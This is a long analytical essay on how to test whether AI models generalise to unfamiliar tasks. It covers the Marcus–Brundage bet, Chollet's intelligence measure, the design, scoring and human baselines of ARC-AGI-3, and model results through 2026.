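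If AI systems can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. According to a later note in the post, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and readers shouldn't infer Marcus's from them. Both men also pledged to donate their own sum whoever wins, with the winner choosing where his own donation goes. Because neither saves money by being right, the odds are a weaker guide to belief than in an ordinary bet.

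Judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the outcome, and they may consult anyone and take months to do so. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no company has tried. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because those depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

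Only the tenth task has a numerical pass mark. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording with Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, and they arrived at a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may build only on results already in formal libraries or on a small amount of further reading. The system must convert all 20. This is a demanding standard, since a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would convert all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The terms still list the number of pages of further reading allowed as "TBA".

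The judges haven't had to rule yet, but Marcus has commented on AI's progress on the tasks. While OpenAI was still testing GPT-6 Astra internally, he wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he would be surprised if it scored even five out of ten. On 3 September, the day of its release, Marcus (2026) said in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. Three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The fourth task is a natural candidate for one of these because ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games, but those games are small, and "almost any new video game" covers a much wider range.

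Marcus has a stake in the bet, so his estimate can't replace a ruling. It also concerns an older model than GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by late November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. If that's right, the sixth task could remain difficult even for a model that writes excellent code, because the users may not be able to specify a program properly.

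The ninth and tenth tasks are now open to debate too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) describes a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof and Astra then formalised it. Outside mathematicians still had to scrutinise it. Even if the proof holds, the judges would have to decide whether solving a famous problem shifts a paradigm and how much the staff contributed. One formalised proof also falls far short of the required 20 out of 20. Before Astra's release, Davis pointed out that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had spent two years leading a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Davis argued that Buzzard would have been using an AI system if one could have cut that work to weeks.

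People at AI companies are more hopeful about discoveries. Zvi reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect its model Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. He thinks that figure should have been far higher.

### Do the ten tasks ask too much?

One reader responded to the bet that tasks seven to nine went well beyond AGI and verged on superintelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same complaint about several tasks and treats the list as a case of moving the goalposts. It adds that Marcus had helped develop the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, which requires much less. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, gleem suspects that most people would struggle even with the first four tasks, which are supposedly ordinary, and notes that nobody measures human intelligence this way. The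 third task supports that suspicion, since most adults can't write an obituary to the standard of the New York Times.

The pass mark makes the problem worse. Someone who could do all four ordinary tasks and both expert ones would score six and fail. Converting proofs as well would bring the score to seven, which is still too low. So Brundage can win the bet only if a system writes books or screenplays worthy of the highest prizes or makes a Nobel-calibre discovery, a standard that hardly anyone alive would meet.

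The accusation of moved goalposts is weak, because Marcus published the list 20 months before Astra came out and Brundage, an optimist, agreed to it. Brundage was backing his own forecast of what AI would do by 2027, at odds that called for more than 90% confidence, rather than accepting a definition of AGI. The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but that doesn't commit either of them to treating seven as evidence against it. Some readers also thought the bar was reachable, including one who commented on Marcus and Brundage's post that the seventh and eighth tasks could be feasible.

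A better reply to the comparison with ordinary people is that a person has only one lifetime and must choose between law and screenwriting, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about both. It's therefore reasonable to expect more breadth from the model than from any individual. That justifies asking it for many kinds of work, but not for the best work in the world in any of them.

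The critics are right that the list is a poor definition of AGI. If Marcus uses it to rebut the claim that AGI has arrived, he is applying a stricter standard than the educated-adult definition he helped to write. The list still works as a bet, though the results on individual tasks will be more informative than who wins. Brundage would lose if a system did only the first six tasks and the tenth, but that system could learn almost any new video game within hours, and a skeptic who learned nothing from that would be hard to take seriously. Marcus himself has indicated that five out of ten would already surprise him.

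Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have expected Marcus to win his bet and AI to do much of what he listed a little later. In an early set of forecasts on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasts on related questions put the chance at 96% that AI would reach more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030, and at 99% that it would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.

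### Predictions that imply a condition

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, expects that none of the known ways of improving AI will lead to AGI, so he rejects both the broad and narrow versions of the scaling view. He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He also thought that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at some fixed tasks, but that they would fail badly outside those tasks.

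His most useful prediction is that reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. Marcus gives a reason for this in his post on the unreleased Astra. Developers can generate as many mathematical problems as they like and check the answers with software, but they can't do that for a military strategy. If a company trained a model only on mathematics and code, and the model then became much better at strategy or at running a business, both men would have to revise their views, because they had predicted that such gains wouldn't carry over.

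Other predictions in the essay rule out very little. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but added that this might take years longer. He also predicted that reports of AI systems innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He had examples of such reports, but a reader who treats the prediction as a rule has a reason to dismiss the next report before reading it.

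Ruthenis did name one exception, writing that if AI solved mathematics, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions. He didn't define solving mathematics, so nobody else can tell when the exception applies. AGI Society notes that OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but Ruthenis had said FrontierMath was not that difficult, so he can fairly say that this result isn't what he meant.

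When a commenter asked which observations would change his mind, Ruthenis linked to a list. Another commenter complained that the list amounted to waiting until language models were AGI, and said it included finishing a Pokémon game on the first attempt, solving coding and making human decision-makers unnecessary. A third defended the list, arguing that Ruthenis was right to be wary of easier tests because researchers had often believed a task required general intelligence until a narrow system did it, as happened with chess. The defender acknowledged that this approach means we may not know AGI is close until the last moment.

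Another LessWrong commenter believes that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism and that a system with it would rapidly become far more powerful. Asked for a test, he suggested a board game about as complex as chess that the model has never seen, with the rules explained in words. A model without general intelligence would play worse than an average person who was also new to the game. But he said he wouldn't put much weight on the result unless people first settled how complex the game must be and how much it must differ from known games. He doubted they could, because nobody knows which differences are easy for a model to bridge.

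He expects no test of behaviour to persuade him until the evidence is overwhelming, such as an AI founding a new scientific field without human steering. He would also accept interpretability results, which are findings about the computation inside a model, but researchers would first have to define general intelligence formally and then look for it in the network. His position is coherent, and he is unusually frank that he might move the goalposts. But nobody has the formal definition yet, so for now almost nothing that people can observe would change his mind.

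Yann LeCun often compares how people and machines learn to drive. In a 2022 position paper, he pointed out that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, while machines still drove less reliably after vastly more training. He has made a similar point about household robots, which can't do chores that a ten-year-old can. The comparison suggests testing how many hours of practice a machine needs to learn to drive. A fair test would let the machine learn about the world beforehand, as the teenager has, but not from recordings of driving, so a robotaxi that drives safely after training on millions of recorded miles would not pass.

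Melanie Mitchell's work suggests that a system would have to show it can grasp abstract concepts. In 2023 she and two colleagues published ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by the concept behind them, such as being inside or outside something. A solver that has grasped the concept should succeed across the whole group, however different the puzzles look, while one that has learned a trick should solve only some of them.

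### How the criteria compare

In the table, a "pattern store" is a system that contains only stored patterns. The entries for LeCun and Mitchell are conditions their work implies, not pledges they made.

| Criterion | Stated before the result? | Measurable? | Possible before AGI? | Would a pattern store also meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2024: critical mass of novel tasks | Yes | Not without a number and access to training data | Yes | No |
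| Chollet, 2024: 80% on ARC without training aimed at it | Yes | The score is; the training is hard to check | Yes | Unlikely |
| Chollet, 2026: rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, after targeted training |
| Marcus, 2024: eight of ten tasks | Yes | By judges; one task has a pass mark | Unlikely | Several tasks, but hardly eight |
| LeCun: driving after about 20 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
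| Mitchell: one concept across varied puzzles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the variations are narrow |
| Ruthenis, 2025: mathematics solved | Yes | Not until someone defines "solved" | Yes | Partly, since answers are easy to check |
| LessWrong commenter: new board game | Yes, but he wouldn't rely on it | Yes, once people agree on the game | Yes | Unlikely |
| LessWrong commenter: interpretability | Yes | Not yet | In principle | No |

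Chollet's first condition bears most directly on generalisation but is among the hardest to score. His 2026 statement is easy to score, but targeted training could satisfy it. Skeptics often have to choose between a public numerical target, which a company might reach without showing the ability in question, and a description of the ability itself, which leaves people to argue about whether a system has it.

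### What makes a bet resolve cleanly

Bets on numbers are the easiest to settle. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of one in six. A crash means that at least two of three revenue figures, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business, fall below stated amounts. The result won't show whether models generalise, since a company can earn a lot from models that only handle familiar tasks.

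*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* comes closer to answering the question. It proposed a bet of up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of a list of events would occur by January 2026. One event was a model scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Anyone can check such a score, but Chollet regards school-style tests as tests of memory, so he could have taken and lost this bet without changing his mind.

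Economic bets have a similar weakness. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen largely sides with a bet that measures such as income inequality will stay within set limits, but also expects models to keep beating benchmarks faster than optimists predict. Slow adoption or a change in tax policy could decide such a bet regardless of what the models can do. A date alone doesn't make a forecast easy to settle either. The title of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* is a clear forecast only if people agree by then on what AGI is, and Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for it.

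An agreed test therefore works better for a narrower claim. The fourth task in Marcus's list, which involves video games, would make a good test. The two sides could commission 20 games from a studio that neither controls, after the model's training has ended. They would fix the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and give human newcomers the same amount of time. They might count it as a pass if the model matched the median newcomer in at least 15 games. A referee would rule on disputes, and the company would have to report every run. Davis wanted the same disclosure when OpenAI announced that Astra had proved ten mathematical conjectures. He wrote that ten successes out of ten conjectures picked at random would be amazing, but ten out of many thousands would also reveal a lot about the model's limits.

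Both sides should also write down how likely they think a pass is. If the scaling advocate says 80% and the skeptic says 10%, an observer who takes these as fair statements of what each view predicts should multiply the odds in favour of the advocate's view by eight after a pass and divide them by 4.5 after a failure. If both say 60%, they should look for a different test before paying for the games, because the result would not favour either view. They should publish the number of games the system succeeded at as well as the verdict, because a failure with 14 of the required 15 should worry the skeptic, while a failure with only two should not.

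## How can a test show adaptation to an unfamiliar task?

Chollet's 2024 condition requires tasks that are truly novel to a model. Testers can make novelty likely, but outsiders can't confirm it without the model's training data. Companies seldom publish that data, which may include practice tasks they generated privately. Even full access wouldn't prove that a task is novel, because a search can find copies of a puzzle but may miss the method for solving it, which may be in the data in a form that shares no words or symbols with the puzzle. If a puzzle requires reflecting a shape in a line, for example, the model may have learned how from a geometry lesson or from a program for flipping photographs. A task that is new to one model may also be routine for its successor.

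### Chollet's formal measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) turned his distinction between skill and intelligence into a formula. In simplified form, it is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is the score the system reaches on a task. Chollet defines the other quantities by reference to the shortest computer program that does the task equally well:

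- Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that is still missing if one already has the shortest program that does best on the practice material. It is zero if the practice covers everything in the test.
- Priors are the share of the program that the system already contains before it starts practising.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a fraction of the program's length.

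The full version also weights the tasks and averages over the different courses of practice a system might have had.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and both reach a skill of 0.8. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each system starts with priors of 0.1. The first needs only 0.1 of experience to reach that skill, while the second needs 0.7.

First system: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.0

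Second system: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5

The first system is four times as efficient as the second, though a test of skill alone would rate them equal. The second system's developers couldn't improve its result by moving most of the practice into earlier training, because its priors would rise to 0.7 and its experience would fall to 0.1, leaving the sum at 0.8. If the practice also covered most of the positions in the test, the generalisation difficulty might fall to 0.1, and the result would then fall to 0.1. Targeted training therefore doesn't raise a system's intelligence on this measure, however much it raises the test score.

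Nobody can calculate the measure for a real language model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task and outsiders don't know how much of that program a model already contains. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it, which is all the dispute about generalisation requires.

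### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet designed ARC to approximate his measure by limiting the priors and experience a solver could draw on, so that these would not explain differences in skill. The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver has to construct the whole answer grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of three worked examples per puzzle and a limit of two attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't improve by practising one rule thousands of times.

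Brute force could solve part of the first version. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. A puzzle may require several steps in a particular order, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver must work out. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version.

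ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Players know which actions are available, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. They have to find this out by playing, whereas solvers of the earlier versions got all their information from the examples.

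Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with exceptions for some introductory levels.

ARC Prize also checked that the games differ from each other. It tested whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as their two separate solutions combined. For instance, if each separate solution takes 200 lines and a single 200-line program solves both games, the games are probably too similar. The check helps prevent a player from learning one game and then solving the rest with little further learning. It can't show that a game is new to a model, because nobody can run the same comparison against everything in the model's training.

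### Core knowledge and secret tasks

All three tests are meant to require only core knowledge, the basic concepts that, according to Chollet and Knoop's report, children typically acquire before the age of four. This knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that a shape can be symmetrical or inside another, and that some things pursue goals. ARC-AGI-3's designers also had to avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". If a game required chemistry, a model might beat people because it had read more about chemistry.

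The restriction limits what a task requires, but a solver can still draw on other experience. A model may have trained on thousands of grid puzzles, and most adults have played video games. The game ls20 gives the player three lives, a convention familiar to people who play such games but not part of core knowledge. Knowing this convention gives some players a small head start and may help models too, since their training data includes text about video games.

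ARC Prize divides the tasks into sets to stop models from memorising answers. The public set shows developers what the tasks are like. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to produce official scores for commercial models, and this set could leak because ARC Prize must send it to the companies' servers. ARC Prize keeps the fully private set for its competition and shares it with very few partners.

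Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on imitations. The model can invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of rounds, it may have trained on something close to every private puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with the first two tests, though they can't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it helped.

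ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. Only 25 games are public, and each of the other sets has 55. To show that scores on the public games mean little, ARC Prize released software that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. But because the private games are secret, outsiders have to take ARC Prize's word that they are both different and fair.

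ARC Prize also tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for the test. It compares a suitable model to a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of the games. It can reject a harness that contains advice about ARC-AGI-3, but it can't tell whether a company trained its model on similar games, so this part of the rule depends on the company's honesty.

### Do models fail because of the format?

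Patel objects that models struggle with grids because they receive them as strings of numbers. This objection also applies to ARC-AGI-3, where a single frame contains 4,096 numbers.

*DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games with hidden rules, tested this by recreating five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five but had scored only 0.40% on the official semi-private set. The contrast supports the objection, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Some of the original logic was spatial and was lost in the conversion to text, the public games are easier, and the official score also depends on the number of moves.

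In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize rejects the objection. On a variant of one game, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University built. ARC Prize concludes that models can perceive the games well enough when they have the right strategy. But the harness also let the model run code to extract information from earlier frames, which may have made up for poor perception. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness, so better tools were not always enough. Researchers were still arguing about this in November 2026, as the title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows.

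A cleaner experiment would present the same unseen games as numbers, text and images, and would also have people play from the numbers. Until someone runs it, the format is a good reason to be cautious about low scores but not to discount high ones, since a model that does well can evidently handle the format.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC Prize scores each completed level by action efficiency. If the human baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is:

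S = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that needs 10 actions where the baseline is also 10 scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Squaring makes the penalty for blind trial and error much harsher, since a simple ratio would have given 50% and 10%. (The formula printed in ARC Prize's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

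The 100-action example illustrates the formula but couldn't occur in an official run. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median for a level, which would be about 50 actions here. The lowest score for completing a level is therefore about 4%, and a model that would have needed 100 actions scores zero on that level.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. Another model that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. The total doesn't show how many levels a model completed, so readers need that number too.

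The score counts only moves in the game as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and although a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars, the score doesn't include this expense. This fits Chollet's measure, in which experience means information from the task, not computation. But the denominator of his measure includes both priors and experience, and the score accounts only for experience. A model that had practised on similar games would need fewer actions, so its score would look like efficient learning.

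### Who sets the human baseline?

Critics and ARC Prize have described different baselines because ARC Prize changed the rule. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Under the rule in the current version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper, dated 20 April, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed a level by number of actions and uses the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people complete the level. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a visual harness for such games, describes the same rule.

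ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it changed the baseline because the old one was too strict. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best possible result out of reach. This change and a rise in the cap from 100% to 115% together increased scores by only about half a percentage point.

The new baseline still leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, an objection raised in *momom2's Shortform*. This matters because many people failed. ARC Prize required only two of the roughly ten people who tried each game to finish it. Records for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, show 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

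At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The critics are right that this comparison is misleading. The human score means that people finished every game, though not the same people each time. The AI score is an average of squared efficiency, on which a typical person would not score 100%.

ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* puts the average human score at 60%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the human score should be about 53% instead of the advertised 100%. The latter adds that participants had little reason to persist, since they had 90 minutes and could earn more by skipping hard puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 kept the 90-minute sessions and paid participants $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of people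 who rushed through games with minimal effort, but the median failed attempt still lasted only 5.9 minutes, although players could have spent at least 20. Some of those players might have succeeded if they had kept going, so 42% may understate what people can do.

Even allowing for this, the models that scored below 1% did badly. The best of them, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Completing a level earns at least about 4% for that level, so it can't have completed more than an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. Leaving failed players out of the baseline makes it more impressive when a model beats it, as Astra later did, because the model has outperformed the median successful player and not just the median participant.

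### A small and closed world

ARC Prize is cautious about high scores partly because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike much real work. A manager who asks for a better product may not know what would make it better, and may change her mind after seeing the first attempt. But a test like this has to be closed to some extent, because testers can count the actions needed to reach a goal only if everyone agrees when the player has reached it.

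A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can quickly learn small, rule-bound worlds, provided its developers hadn't trained it on similar ones. It doesn't show whether the system can decide what is worth doing when the task has no built-in goal. Testing that would require a different kind of test rather than more games of the same type.

### New problems and invented rules

Testers can also use problems written after a model's training ended. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, sets new problems every year, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Testers can easily check when the problems were written, they needn't keep them secret afterwards, and they can compare the model's results with the contestants'. But a model can often solve a new problem with a known method. In their report, Chollet and Knoop treat the gold medal as a sign that AI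 reasoning still depends on knowledge, because mathematics is well covered in training and its answers are easy to verify. The model may also have seen the problems if the company updated it after its stated training cutoff, or it may find them if it can search the web. Once the problems are public, they may end up in the next model's training data.

A third approach is to invent a language or a system of rules for the test, as *DiG-bench* does with its hidden-rule games. The tester then controls every part of the task and can make a fresh version for each model. But the parts may still be familiar. An invented language with nouns, verbs and a fixed word order resembles thousands of real ones, and a model may have a template for learning it. Chollet explained Gemini 1.5's translation of a rare language this way. If the tester removes every familiar pattern, people may find the task impossible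 too, and then a model's failure reveals little about how far it is from human ability.

| Method | What makes the task new | What may still be familiar | How long it stays new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret games, as in ARC-AGI-3 | Secrecy and unusual mechanics | The format, and any lookalikes used in training | Until the games leak or developers train on close imitations |
| Problems written after training | The date | The method of solution | Until the next model's training |
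| Invented languages and rules | The tester's design | The parts and how they fit together | As long as the tester keeps inventing |

Invented rules give testers the most control, and testers can strengthen this method by borrowing from the other two. They could write the rules after the model's training has ended and keep them secret until the test. They could also make the tasks gradually less familiar, starting with a known rule in new symbols, then combining known rules in an unusual way, and finally using a rule that no expert they consult can match to an existing one. If the system only has stored methods, its score should drop sharply over the series. Human scores on the same test would show how much harder the later tasks are in themselves.

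Testers should also vary the number of examples. Suppose two models both solve 90% of the hardest tasks after seeing 16 examples of each rule, but after two examples one solves 80% and the other 20%. A tester who gave only the 16-example version would rate them equal and miss the difference in learning efficiency that Chollet's measure is meant to capture.

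## What happened when models passed the ARC tests?

Chollet's 2024 condition got its first real test within six months, when OpenAI's model o3 did well on the original ARC puzzles. ARC Prize brought out two harder versions, and models came close to a perfect score on each of them much sooner than they had on the original. The main results are:

| Date | Test | System | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
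| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% | Within a $10,000 limit on computing |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 87.5% | About 172 times as much computation |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% | |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini Pro | 0.37% | Official harness |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official harness |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | |
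| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

### o3 and the first version

On his blog, the programmer Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase". Chollet also said that o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. Scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, four years later. Willison also quotes Chollet writing in February 2024 that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", so Chollet had changed his mind about what OpenAI's systems could do.

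Patel had asked Chollet about a score of 80% within a year. The expensive run passed that mark in six months, and the cheaper one fell a little short. But Chollet had added the condition that the developers must not have tried to anticipate the test in training, and OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training set. Taken strictly, the condition rules the result out, but the context makes this less clear. Chollet had worried about training on millions or billions of similar puzzles, whereas ARC Prize publishes some puzzles so that developers can see what the tasks are like. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI also generated puzzles of its own. To his credit, Chollet didn't use the condition to dismiss the result.

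He offered an explanation that preserved much of his earlier view. He thought that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a small program written in ordinary language, and that a second model probably judged which ones to pursue. He called this speculation, since OpenAI hadn't published the method. Such a search would at least explain the cost. The cheaper set-up cost $6,677 on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Willison multiplied that total by 172 to estimate that the expensive one cost roughly $1.15 million, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

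Willison wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model. Skeptics could use that doubt to protect the claim that language models can't adapt, because no result could disprove it if any model that adapts stops counting as a language model. Chollet, however, made a prediction that could have failed. He expected o3 to score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He had seen some early data, so the prediction was less risky than it might look.

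Chollet's account of what the first test had measured is harder to defend. In January 2025 he called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. He wrote that passing it showed a system had some fluid intelligence, but showed little about how close the system was to human intelligence. In his 2019 paper, however, he had argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between AI systems and people. Anyone who took that at face value would have expected a score of 87.5% to reveal quite a lot about how close a system was to human intelligence. So the charge that he moved the goalposts has some merit when applied to his 2019 description of the test, but not to his 2024 condition, which concerned only the path to AGI.

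### ARC-AGI-2 and the complaint about knowledge

o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, well inside Chollet's forecast. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats the test as a necessary condition, meaning that a system that fails it isn't AGI and a system that passes might still not be. It also recommends the leaderboards for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 as the best available gauge of progress towards AGI. By that gauge, progress was about to become very fast.

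In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in September, according to a post collected in Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Chollet and colleagues had already given a reason to discount such scores. In January 2026 they argued that the reasoning of leading models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that the models reason well only where their training supplied the relevant knowledge. They noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all reported ARC scores in documents published with their 2025 models. A company that advertises a score has a reason to train for it, and Chollet and colleagues suspected that the training data contained imitations of the puzzles.

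If they were right, high scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't meet the 2024 condition, because the tasks weren't novel to the models. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they were right, but their complaint did imply a prediction that people could test. A model that depends on what it has learned about grid puzzles should do badly when the format changes, and ARC-AGI-3 changed the format two months later.

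### From under 1% to 30%

At first the models did very badly. Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026), a newsletter, gives the launch scores as 0.37% for Google's Gemini Pro, 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus and zero for Grok. Sol, which had nearly solved the two earlier tests, scored 7.8% in July. This was what the knowledge explanation predicted. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, about four times Sol's result.

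On 29 July, OpenAI published another explanation for Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 frames, and Sol also lost its early discoveries.

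OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to retain the model's reasoning and one to summarise long conversations (compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

This weakens the argument that the early scores seemed to support. A model that loses its earlier plans will do badly whether or not its training covered the game, so some of the sharp drop in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness. The harness can't explain the whole drop, because Sol still scored below the estimated human average with its memory restored.

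The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol got its score on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones used for official scores. Sol may have been at least as good as Opus 5, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

### Chollet's rule for fair harnesses

Chollet replied to OpenAI that testers shouldn't accept a harness that is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contains knowledge of its format. He said they may use general settings that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He admitted that models from different providers would then be tested under somewhat different conditions, which he found acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder interpreted this as a concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

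The rule is sensible because it separates help with remembering from help with the puzzles. A harness can retain a model's reasoning without revealing what any button does, but an instruction in the harness such as "try clicking on the odd-coloured square" would reveal that.

By September, ARC Prize was using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model decides what to write in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

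Suppose that on move 12 Astra finds that a yellow button turns a bar, and hypothesizes that a door will open when the bar is upright. Under the Standard harness, this idea carries over to later moves only if Astra writes it down. If its notes mention the button but not the door, Astra has to come up with the idea again. Under the Provider Adapter, the idea can carry over without a note.

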